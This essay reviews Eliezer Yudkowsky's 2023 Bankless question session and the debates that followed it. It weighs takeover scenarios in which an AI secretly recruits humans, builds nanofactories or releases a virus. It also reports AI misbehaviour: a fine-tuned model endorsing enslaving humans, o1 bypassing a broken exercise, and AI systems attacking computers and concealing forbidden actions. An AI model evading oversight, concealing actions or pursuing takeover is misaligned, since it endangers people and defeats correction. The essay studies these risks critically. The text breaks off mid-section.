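# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Bankless question session on AI takeover and shutdown

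## The podcast episode and the question session of early 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who expects advanced artificial intelligence to kill everyone on Earth. He started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that looks for ways to prevent that outcome. He argued for this view on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, in the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, released on 20 February 2023. Shortly afterward, the hosts brought him back for a live session on Twitter Spaces, Twitter's public audio format, and put their listeners' objections to him.

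Yudkowsky thinks companies are on course to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one, and that this will kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms any human, and human civilization as a whole, at every cognitive task. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

### How the session came about

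The hosts had planned to end the episode by discussing how crypto, the metaverse and AI might fit together. They dropped the plan partway through because, as Adams told Yudkowsky, it all felt pointless by then. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams admitted that he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but did not know enough to do it. He also thought the hosts had asked too many questions at once. After the recording stopped, Yudkowsky had offered to come back and take questions if enough listeners wanted him to.

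Bankless sold its episodes as collectibles, which it described at their launch as limited-edition NFTs (blockchain tokens that record who owns a digital item) for the "100 true fans" of each one. It already invited its top collectors onto Twitter Spaces to discuss episodes with the hosts, which is why Adams signed off by calling the session a "collectibles call". For the Yudkowsky episode, Bankless (2023) issued 100 tokens and promised a tenth of the proceeds to MIRI. MIRI had taken large cryptocurrency donations before, and Adams named Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, among the donors.

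It took a few weeks to produce a usable transcript of the episode and the question session. On 28 February, a LessWrong user called vonk posted *Transcript* (2023), based on a machine transcription of audio that skipped in places. Correcting the misheard words alone took vonk more than eight hours. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, still found so many errors that he doubted the transcript would be useful to anyone who did not read it extremely carefully. On 13 March he published a corrected text of both the episode and the session, and vonk then replaced the original wording with his. Bensinger left out roughly the first fifteen minutes of the session, which were promotion for Bankless. He marked three gaps with "[??]" where he could not make out the words, and at least one number is a guess. The text reads "[10?]" where Yudkowsky estimates how many times more money AI companies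 could spend on alignment and still fall far short.

### What the episode had already argued

The listeners' questions are hard to follow without the episode, in which Yudkowsky explained superintelligence through an idea his hosts knew from finance. An ordinary investor cannot out-guess the market price of Microsoft stock. The price may well be wrong, but it already reflects whatever that investor knows, so it is efficient relative to the investor. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, has the same advantage in choosing actions. Its move may not be the best one, but a person who swaps it for another will do worse. A superintelligence would have this relative efficiency over all of humanity, in everything, so anyone who thinks they see a better way for it to reach its goals is mistaken.

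Yudkowsky therefore compared forecasting what a superintelligence would do to forecasting a chess game against Stockfish. Players can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will win. Likewise, he did not claim to know what a superintelligence would do, only that the world would end up in some state that it ranked highly. He argued that it would rank any state in which people were still alive below one in which their atoms served some purpose it cared about, so predicting that everyone survives is like predicting that Stockfish will blunder.

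The comparison to the chess program Stockfish is a good one, but it assumes a fair start, since Stockfish begins each game with the same sixteen pieces as its opponent. A commenter under vonk's *Transcript* pointed out that even a perfect Go player could not beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, after giving it a handicap of 20. A player who is better at every move can still lose from a bad enough position, and an AI that starts as software on somebody else's computers might be in one.

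In the episode, Yudkowsky answered with a story about how the AI gets from there to physical power. A research lab makes a big advance, perhaps because it can suddenly afford ten times as many chips or because of a new algorithm. Its AI crosses some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and the improvements build on each other. The AI keeps quiet about this. It emails instructions to a laboratory that makes DNA and proteins to order, and has the proteins mailed to a hapless person, who mixes them for money. The mixture yields a new kind of ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. This one builds with diamondoid, a material in which covalent bonds join the atoms, as in diamond. These bonds are much stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein in shape. The ribosome makes tiny diamondoid bacteria, which multiply using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen,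 oxygen and nitrogen in the air. In Yudkowsky's telling, "everybody on earth falls over dead in the same second" a couple of days later.

Yudkowsky offered this plan as the least an AI could come up with, since one as clever as he is would think of it and a cleverer one might find something better. That reasoning holds only if the plan would work, which depends on whether chemistry permits such machines, however clever their designer.

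Yudkowsky insisted that the AI would do this because it cared about something other than people, not because it hated them. Its makers did not know how to make it care about people. His main evidence was natural selection, which he treated as the one known case of a simple optimisation process producing general intelligence. For millions of generations it selected only for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning the number of copies of one's genes in the next generation, including copies carried by relatives. Yet humans had no idea what genes were until scientists discovered them. They had instead evolved drives that happened to lead to children in the ancestral environment. In a different environment, those drives no longer reliably promote genetic fitness. People have sex with condoms, and they like ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat together than anything their ancestors could have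 found. If selection had made people want genetic fitness itself, Yudkowsky said, men would be fighting for the right to donate to sperm banks.

Developers train current AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time so that its output scores better. Yudkowsky argued that no law of physics or mathematics requires this to produce a mind that wants what its makers scored it on. He offered a guess, which he called primitive and wild, that an AI trained very hard to predict humans might come to like small artificial things that fit its notion of "human" and are easier to predict than real humans, much as people came to like ice cream.

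The evolution story works as a counterexample because it shows that optimising hard for X can produce a mind that wants Y, but a single case can't establish how often this happens. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent differs from natural selection, which has a much narrower information bottleneck that pushes it towards simple solutions. He therefore expected gradient descent to give stranger and possibly worse results. But the less the two processes have in common, the less we can learn about one from the history of the other. Human developers can also look at what they are building and change the training halfway through, which natural selection could not do.

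### What the listeners asked

Adams opened by asking how one keeps fighting without hope. The objections and questions that followed began with how software could act in the physical world, whether that would take better robots first, and why an AI would not simply leave Earth or live alongside people as people do with animals. Next were what AI companies were doing about alignment, what OpenAI ought to do, and whether advancing AI is bad in itself. Then came whether all this was mere "doomerism", whether training on human writing gives an AI human values, and whether human ingenuity, or an AI's, might solve alignment in time. After that, the questions were whether it makes sense to plan thirty years ahead and how humanity, if it is still around in a century, will have managed it.

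The first listener, who went by Luke ethwalker, misremembered the episode's weapon as a virus. But he was right that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario had a weak spot, because it needed a human to mix the proteins.

The transcript contains no proposal for an international halt to AI training. The closest passage is Adams's guess that Yudkowsky would want OpenAI to stop work altogether, to which Yudkowsky replied with advice for that company alone. Such a proposal probably wasn't lost in editing, because the minutes Bensinger cut were advertising and the three gaps he left fall in remarks about farm animals, failed prophecies and the rewards of publishing research. Yudkowsky proposed an international halt about a month later, in TIME magazine.

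### The charge of doomerism

Adams raised the usual objection that every generation thinks it is the last. On this view, people once expected nuclear war to kill everyone, then a pandemic, and AI is just the newest "death cult".

Yudkowsky began by granting more of this than one might expect. Someone who knows nothing about nuclear weapons or AI, except that somebody has said each would destroy the world, really cannot tell the two apart. For such a person he suggested Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating a chance from a short track record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at

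(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With one past claim of doom and no doom, *s* is 0 and *n* is 1, so the formula gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3. The formula starts from total ignorance, treating every underlying rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one failure, each rate is weighted in proportion to 1 − *p*, which makes high rates less believable, and the weighted average of *p* is 1/3.

One in three is still a high risk, but Yudkowsky brought up the figure because it is very easy to change. Adding the pandemic lowers it to 1/4. With ten failed prophecies it is 1/12, and with a hundred it is 1/102, a little under one percent. He asked why one shouldn't also count the next-door neighbour who once said the sky was falling, since the arithmetic doesn't determine which prophecies belong on the list. He did not mention another problem, which is that only living people can keep such a list, so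 every prediction of the end of the world on it will have failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous.

He concluded that one cannot learn how the world works "by psychoanalyzing the people talking about it" and has to look at the thing itself. In his account, nuclear war has not happened because nobody stands to profit from setting off a few bombs and everybody can see what would follow. He offered a different picture for AI, in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of a billion pounds of laundry detergent. Smaller heaps produce gold, a large enough heap ignites the atmosphere, and no one can calculate how large is too large. The labs collecting the gold do not want to hear about the danger to the atmosphere. If that picture is accurate, the reasons nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 do not apply to AI, and the failed prediction of nuclear war is very weak evidence about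 whether the prediction of AI catastrophe will fail too.

Yudkowsky is right that counting prophecies cannot replace knowing how the technology works, but he overstates the point when he calls reasoning from the psychology of doomsayers a trap with no way out. Someone who can't yet judge the technical case can reasonably start with a track record, and Adams had said that he was in that position. People who study the technology also reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky had told the hosts in the episode that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, held a coherent technical view and disagreed with him.

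Yudkowsky also told the session that his claim about AI is falsifiable, and added that if it fails to be falsified, everyone is dead. This is mostly a fair use of the term. A falsifiable claim is one that some possible observation would refute, and this one would be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence without having solved alignment and people lived. Survivors could see this, but nobody would be left to see the claim confirmed. So the claim passes the formal test, but nobody who took it seriously would agree to run the experiment. Sciences normally learn by getting things wrong and trying again, as Yudkowsky said in the episode, and his central complaint about this problem is that nobody would survive the first serious error to try again.

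In the episode, Yudkowsky made one prediction that could count against him early: superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. If weaker AIs killed a million people and humanity survived, that prediction would be wrong. Readers of *Full Transcript* (2023), the first LessWrong text of the episode, also discussed in the comments what would count as evidence against him. One reported that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares expected little new evidence for or against their view until shortly before the end, and that people who disagreed found this very frustrating. Another asked whether a century of well-behaved AI would change believers' minds, or whether they would conclude that the machines were waiting. The reply was that a superintelligence would not wait long, because a rival might appear. On that view, even a few years without disaster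 after a real superintelligence was built would be strong evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong, but a few such years with weaker systems would not, since he had said in the episode that ChatGPT posed no such danger.

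## How an AI could gain physical power, and why it would not spare people

Luke ethwalker objected that an AI might have a use for people's atoms but would still need someone to act for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered by asking the audience to imagine a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. He said the copies would easily find people to help them, and joked in *Transcript* that Bing, Microsoft's new chatbot, already had supporters. But people would be "glacially slow" by the copies' standards, so the copies would use them mainly to build something faster.

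His answer has four steps, and each rests on a premise that he mostly left unstated:

1. The AI starts out connected to the internet. This assumes that its makers have not cut it off, or that it has found a way around them.
2. It gets people to do things for it. This assumes that enough of them will help, for money or out of sympathy, without knowing or minding what the work is for.
3. Their work produces nanofactories, hypothetical machines that build products by placing molecules precisely. This assumes that such machines are possible and that the AI can invent them.
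4. The AI stops needing people. This assumes that the nanofactories can take over everything people did for it, including supplying power and making chips.

Yudkowsky added that the AI need not announce any of this while it is happening. The scenario assumes that nobody who could stop it finds out in time.

Hoffman doubted that today's robots were good enough. Yudkowsky replied that the plan depends on the AI being smart, not on which technology humans already have. He argued that humans got where they are by inventing things that had not existed before, rather than by making very clever use of the grass and trees on the savanna. A better inventor could do the same through the people and devices already online.

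The whole chain depends on this premise. If the AI had to wait for human engineers to build better robots, it would need people for years, and they would have those years to catch it. The savanna comparison is a good reason to expect inventions that nobody has foreseen, but it is a worse guide to how quickly they would come, since humans took a very long time to produce theirs and spent much of it trying things out.

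### What thinking 10,000 times faster would buy

An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human would do about 27 years' worth of human thinking in one day. If someone took an hour to answer its email, it would have the equivalent of nearly fourteen months to think while it waited. Its speed would not make a day-long laboratory experiment finish any sooner.

Suppose a project takes human researchers ten years, one of which they spend waiting for experiments to finish. Thinking 10,000 times faster cuts the other nine years to about eight hours, but the project still takes a year. If waiting took up only a hundredth of the ten years, the project would take about five weeks. So the size of the speedup matters much less than the share of time spent waiting. Having a billion minds instead of one doesn't make a chemical reaction run faster either.

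Nobody in the session asked Yudkowsky whether the need to run experiments would limit an AI. He would probably have said that better thinkers need fewer experiments, and that Eric Drexler had already done much of the analysis on paper in *Nanosystems*, the book on molecular machines that Yudkowsky referred the audience to. The online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the question directly in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It says that an AI can run many tests at once and accept messy data, because a fast thinker can sort it out with little effort. The AI can also replace slow equipment. For example, it might order a single bacterium that makes many drugs instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one at a time.

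These answers are good when the experiments don't depend on each other, but they help less when each experiment has to build on the result of the last. Somebody also has to make the first fast equipment with slow equipment. The objection is therefore strongest at the start, when the AI still relies on people to act for it and has the most to lose if they notice.

### Whether anyone would notice

The LessWrong readers who first discussed the session disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had argued for the AI's powers or just assumed them. One commenter under *Transcript* called his reasoning "magical thinking". The commenter accepted that nanomachines might be possible, but objected that Yudkowsky went straight from there to an AI that builds them in record time, spreads them everywhere and stays hidden throughout. He added that some things can't be done, even by 100,000 von Neumanns thinking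 for a million years. Another commenter replied that it was unfair to call these claims assumptions, because Yudkowsky had defended them at length elsewhere. That's true, but it doesn't settle whether the nanomachines would work.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been debating Yudkowsky for more than a decade, appeared in April 2023 on Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). He had not heard Yudkowsky's episode, so he responded to the scenario as he knew it from their earlier debates. In that scenario, an AI no better than many others is given the task of improving itself. It finds a method that beats everything the rest of the world has, works on almost any task and keeps working through many orders of magnitude. Its owners don't notice. At some point it stops being a tool and becomes an agent with its own plans, and its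 goals drift until it values people only for their atoms. Hanson thought each of these assumptions was somewhat unlikely and the combination very unlikely.

Piling up assumptions like this can make a scenario look less likely than it is, because some of them tend to be true together. As Hanson said, a sudden enough improvement would explain why the owners missed it. His argument about the start of the scenario is stronger. An AI that is still about as capable as its rivals can't hide much, and owners who spot a problem then could set thousands of other AIs against it. He also cited Drexler, who expects most advanced AIs to do narrow jobs. A superb route planner has no obvious reason to plan for its own future. Yudkowsky relies on Drexler's machines for the third step of the scenario, but Drexler's view of AI gives a reason to doubt that an ordinary AI would take the first step.

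Companies do sometimes build general agents on purpose, though. Hanson allowed for this, and he expected the makers to know what they had built and to watch it more closely.

### Whether a nanofactory can be built

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (September 2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into what had become of Drexler's idea and traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The real research is called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by mechanically pushing atoms into place instead of letting molecules bump into each other in a liquid or gas.

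Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a project in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory this way. They hoped to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and have nanofactories on sale by 2030. One of the papers titotal examined simulates the first step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and pulls away. Friction can't hold an atom, so the tool has to bond to the carbon. It's like laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The carbon may well come away with the tool, since that takes less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulations this happened four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools also tend to fuse when they meet, which is a serious problem for a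 factory that needs huge numbers of them.

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced just a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without good images, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and got a tiny mechanical switch to work, but it never put any carbon on diamond. Moriarty judged that science was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they ever come. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that they would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

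That is a poor record for a forecaster of human science, but Yudkowsky's 2023 argument was about what an AI could invent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this point in the comments and asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He put the probability of some very powerful nanofactory-like machine at about 50%, and of one made of diamondoid at only 5%. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle, but thought a few years too short. Simulating the chemistry accurately can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, so an AI that thought fast would still have to wait for results. People would then have to order parts and prepare samples at human speed, unless they had already built an automated laboratory.

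Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences commanding an obedient country could build such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal replied that somebody in that country would surely tip off the rest of the world. Kokotajlo also admitted that he had more or less made up his 50%, and told titotal, correctly, that the opposing numbers were no better. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the AI-trends research group Epoch AI, points out that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long an AI of a given ability would take to develop a given technology. The third step of Yudkowsky's chain requires that estimate.

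Diamondoid is the weakest part of the story, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal wrote that the investigation covered one proposed method and was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. An AI that wants to stop depending on people needs machines that can replace them, and ordinary robots might be enough. But they take factories and years to build, and everyone can see them. Without something like a nanofactory, it is much harder to believe that the AI could take over before anyone noticed.

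### The slower takeover in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story that depends less on nanotechnology. In it, a fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which gets copies of itself out of the company's control, makes money online and recruits people who mostly don't know what they are working for. It then has a cancer-causing virus made. The survivors are short of workers and desperate for treatments, so they give AI more computing power and more robots. Molecular machines appear only after Sable has won. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one way an AI could take over and don't claim to know the details.

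The story is easier to believe than the episode's because people openly build the AI's infrastructure themselves, for reasons that seem good at the time. They also have much longer to work out what is happening.

There is now some evidence about two of the links. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it called Project Vend. Claude could email a partner company to ask for physical help, and people restocked the shelves. Claude ran the shop at a loss. The helpers knew they were taking part in an experiment, so the case shows that an AI can easily arrange for people to do physical work, but not that people would help with a plan that might hurt them.

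In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The laboratory ran thousands of tests side by side, as the supplement advises. But the model had to wait for each round to finish before learning from the results, and people still handled the reagents.

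### Why it would not simply leave

A listener called stirs asked why an AI that had got free of people wouldn't go somewhere more interesting and leave them alone. Yudkowsky said that it could if it wanted to, but that it would start colonising the universe slightly earlier if it first used up all the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface.

One commenter under *Transcript* suggested other reasons an AI might leave Earth for space. Earth might not be worth the delay, taking it over might be risky, or people might turn out to be useful. The reply was that the AI doesn't have to choose, because it can send a probe into space and take the Earth as well. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) makes the same point about the Sun, and adds that people would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, even if it never touched them. Soares also argues that an AI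 would have a reason to kill people who have just built one superintelligence, because they might build a rival to it.

The energy argument is weaker than it sounds. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning all the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day of sunlight on the same area. If so, burning every living thing on Earth would give the AI a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of sunlight. The worry about a rival is a stronger argument, at least early on, when people could still do some damage.

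Adams then asked why an AI wouldn't treat people as people treat animals, mostly by ignoring them. Yudkowsky replied that humans keep cows to turn grass into meat because they can't yet design anything better than what natural selection produced. A superintelligence could, he argued, so it could replace people with something more useful. Soares pointed to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. These replies explain why an AI wouldn't keep people as livestock. But Adams had asked about animals in general, and people leave most wild species alone without using them. To explain why an AI wouldn't do the same with people, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the small gain in energy.

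Hanson had a different reason for hope that doesn't require AIs to like people. He told Bankless that the young could kill the retired and take their savings, but they don't, because the same laws protect the young from each other and everyone would wonder who was next. If many AIs share a legal system with people, they might let people live off their savings for the same reason. This wouldn't restrain a single AI that had beaten all its rivals, because it would have nothing to fear from breaking the law.

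This depends on AIs seeing an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. No AI expects to become human the way young people expect to become old. A commenter under Soares's post noted that the colonial powers fought each other constantly, but still expected competing AIs to work together against people. Hanson did not promise that people would be safe either, and thought a war between humans and robots was far more likely than a takeover by one AI.

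### Whether it would care a little

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would only need to care about people a tiny bit to spare them. But he thought building such an AI would be as hard as building one that cared completely. He compared it to a computer that runs DOS, the simple text-based system of early PCs, nearly all the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of it. Such a computer is possible, but somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11.

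The Windows comparison works if caring has to be put into an AI on purpose, because the hard part is then getting the AI to care about the right thing, and how much it cares hardly matters. But nobody put caring into humans on purpose. Yudkowsky said that some people care about cows and chickens because of particular details of human evolution, which won't just recur in an AI. He may be right, but that is a claim about how often caring arises by accident, which the Windows comparison doesn't address.

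Paul Christiano, whose disagreement Yudkowsky had mentioned in the episode, pressed this point in the comments on Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, and that keeping the Earth liveable might slow it down by about a month. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, even a very weak preference for keeping people alive or for killing them would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thought people would spend far more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Minds with messy preferences often care a little about many things, and Christiano saw no good reason to be sure that an AI wouldn't.

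He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AIs fighting each other might take whatever they needed to win, and because a weak AI might find killing people the easiest way to deal with them. An AI might also dislike humans.

Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about this question and had written only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But it might satisfy that preference with an improved copy of humanity, which he counted as killing everyone. He also did not confidently rule out a small future for people on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. This is a significant concession, because Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would die. Another commenter objected that most listeners care much more about whether they and their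 families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2024 with *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argued that an AI that enclosed the Sun would not leave a gap for the Earth just because it would lose so little sunlight by doing so. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. That is the same proportion as $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks.

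People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs and buns cuts one country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law shows only that trading can be better than not trading. It doesn't show that trading is better than taking the other country's land, and it didn't protect horses once their work was worth less than their hay.

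The essay also explains why an AI would want that much sunlight. Companies train AIs to keep going when a problem is hard, because persistent AIs make more money. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a computer security exercise in 2024, a fault kept the target from starting up, and the model found another route to the answer. If an AI were too easygoing, the company or a competitor would build a more persistent one. This is good evidence that AIs will persist at the tasks people give them, but not that they will want every last bit of sunlight. For that, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a hundred different wants would want all of it if more energy could always satisfy even one of them a little better.

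Yudkowsky said he meant the Arnault comparison to refute only the argument that the solar system is so big that even an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. It does refute that, but Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, so whether he does depends on what he wants. Christiano had said the same about AI the year before. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI could supply that even if it had no other planet to use. Yudkowsky is confident that it wouldn't want to, but he doesn't show in either the session or the essay that we can't expect an AI to care even slightly.

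## Whether alignment could be solved in time, by people or by AI

Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to start caring about people by accident. Hoffman passed on a suggestion from the Bankless Discord that an AI might learn to care, because models learn from enormous amounts of data produced by people, and human values must be somewhere in that data.

Yudkowsky saw "a distant glimmer of hope" in training AI to predict what people write. A model that does this has to predict people's decisions, so it probably learns something about how they make them. Some alignment researchers hoped to find human values inside that knowledge and make the AI pursue them. But an alien scientist could learn to predict humans from their hopes, fears and habits without identifying a morality circuit in the brain, and human values may be just as hard to isolate in the AI's knowledge. Even if somebody isolated them,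 nobody knew how to put them in charge of the AI's plans, and an AI can understand values without acting on them.

He didn't think anyone should try this route. He proposed a simpler test: getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cell, without destroying the world. An AI that could copy a strawberry cell by cell would be powerful enough to be dangerous, but the task involves no difficult ethics. If developers can't get a powerful AI to do even this safely, their obstacle is something other than the subtleties of human values.

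Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (March 2023) went through the episode, where Yudkowsky had used the same example. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, thought the strawberry task might be harder than teaching human values. In his experience, a behaviour is generally easier to instil when more data demonstrates it. Nobody has ever duplicated a strawberry, but there are countless examples of people acting on human values. He added that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry, so a training method that did this to an AI would have to work quite differently from the one process known to produce human values. To get a strawberry copied, he would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions and doing science, and then have it work on strawberries under supervision.

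Pope is probably right that the task is a poor example of an easy case. But Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could do the task without destroying the world, not one that cared only about the task. Pope's broadly trained AI would meet that requirement if it still behaved well with that much power. Pope's examples, however, come from people and chatbots that weren't capable of destroying the world.

Their argument over natural selection, Yudkowsky's main example of training for one thing and getting another, was also about whether good behaviour would hold up. Pope replied that selection never shaped anyone's values directly. It shaped the genome, which determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person then learns their values afresh. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who wanted it. Gradient descent adjusts the network that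 does the thinking, and a model trained on human text will have some concept of human values while it is being adjusted. Pope argued that people like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from another trained model that nobody fully understands.

That seriously weakens the evolution argument, but developers could still reward the wrong thing without noticing. In a short reply in the comments, Yudkowsky asked Pope to pick his strongest point, and was surprised that anyone would respond to an unscripted podcast for beginners instead of his more careful published arguments.

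### Giving the AI a good character

A commenter under *Transcript* suggested a way to connect what an AI understands to what it plans. A large language model, an AI trained to predict text, can write as many different characters, and the character it is playing determines how it acts. If developers make a humane character the default, that character's plans draw on the model's understanding of what it means to be humane. The commenter compared this to doing psychiatry and brain surgery on superhuman patients who might grow up to become brain surgeons themselves, but thought it seemed possible, at least as a way to get an AI to care a little.

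Companies now do something close to this. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing "the ideal persona" for Claude among the alignment team's jobs. Experiments also suggest that a model's character matters a great deal, for better and for worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The examples didn't mention ethics, but the trained model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. The misalignment did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

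The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model had apparently learned what sort of assistant would write it. That supports the commenter, because the model's understanding of good and bad conduct affected what it did. But it also means a narrow mistake in training can spoil the model's whole character.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and vague theory instead of evidence. There is more evidence now, and some of it is worrying. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A humane character makes a model behave well most of the time, but developers can't yet rely on it when a model could finish a difficult task by doing something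 forbidden.

### Human ingenuity

Hoffman said that any more of these arguments would make him feel he was in the bargaining phase of death, but he went on to ask how much room Yudkowsky left for a solution that nobody can see yet. Yudkowsky replied that this was the only hope left and the one he was pursuing. But he compared it to hoping that the body will suddenly fight off stage four cancer, which can happen but usually doesn't.

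Yudkowsky had watched people try to solve alignment, and most of them had invented the same handful of bad solutions. They also lacked the feedback that other researchers get. Someone with an idea for making AI more capable can test it and may get a paper and a job if it works, but an idea for aligning a superintelligence can't be tested on one because none exists yet. Researchers can work on getting a chatbot not to threaten its users with death, which Yudkowsky first called a different problem and then a similar one at its core. He said that people who have taken a grant end up doing pretend work because they need to show their funders some progress. Meanwhile, many more people were working on making AI more capable, which was also easier. He thought people would probably not solve alignment before OpenAI "blows up the world", though he did not claim that they never could.

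The complaint about bad solutions is hard to check because Yudkowsky judged them himself. Pope gave an example of Yudkowsky's judgement going wrong. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AIs to make images, had not worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that they had, with less than a day's work.

Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's remark in the episode that if you make a mistake while building your first rocket, it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high. Pope replied that Yudkowsky is an outsider explaining why the rocket won't fly, not its builder, so if one of his reasons is mistaken, the rocket's chances of flying should go up. Pope is right about that, though a mistake by the people building the rocket still lowers its chances.

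The lack of anything to experiment on was Yudkowsky's best reason for pessimism, and the one that has changed most since 2023. Researchers can now study real cases of AIs hiding what they have done. That should make their work less speculative, but these cases exist only because companies have built more capable models, which also means researchers have less time.

Yudkowsky thought some people in the field were doing good work. He named Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was "taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices", the huge tables of numbers that make up a model. If this research, called interpretability, succeeded, people could check an AI's goals without relying on its behavior or statements. Yudkowsky's one reservation was that publishing the results might help people build more capable AI.

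For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts interact. That proved difficult. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on this work. But the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

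Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Others are still optimistic about reading models in detail. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that a model's individual neurons, the small units that do its calculations, are easier to interpret than people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire cut out the weakest 92% of neuron activations, a model's error score rose by only 2.9%, and that most neurons seemed to have a single role. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this is true of their models, whose designs are secret.

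Interpretability has therefore become useful, but it has not given people the complete understanding that Olah's microscope seemed to make possible. Yudkowsky asked whether people would finish in time, so the change of plan is some evidence for his pessimism.

### Asking an AI to solve it

Adams then asked whether a "reasonably intelligent, maybe almost superintelligent AI" could tell people how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky gave three arguments against relying on this.

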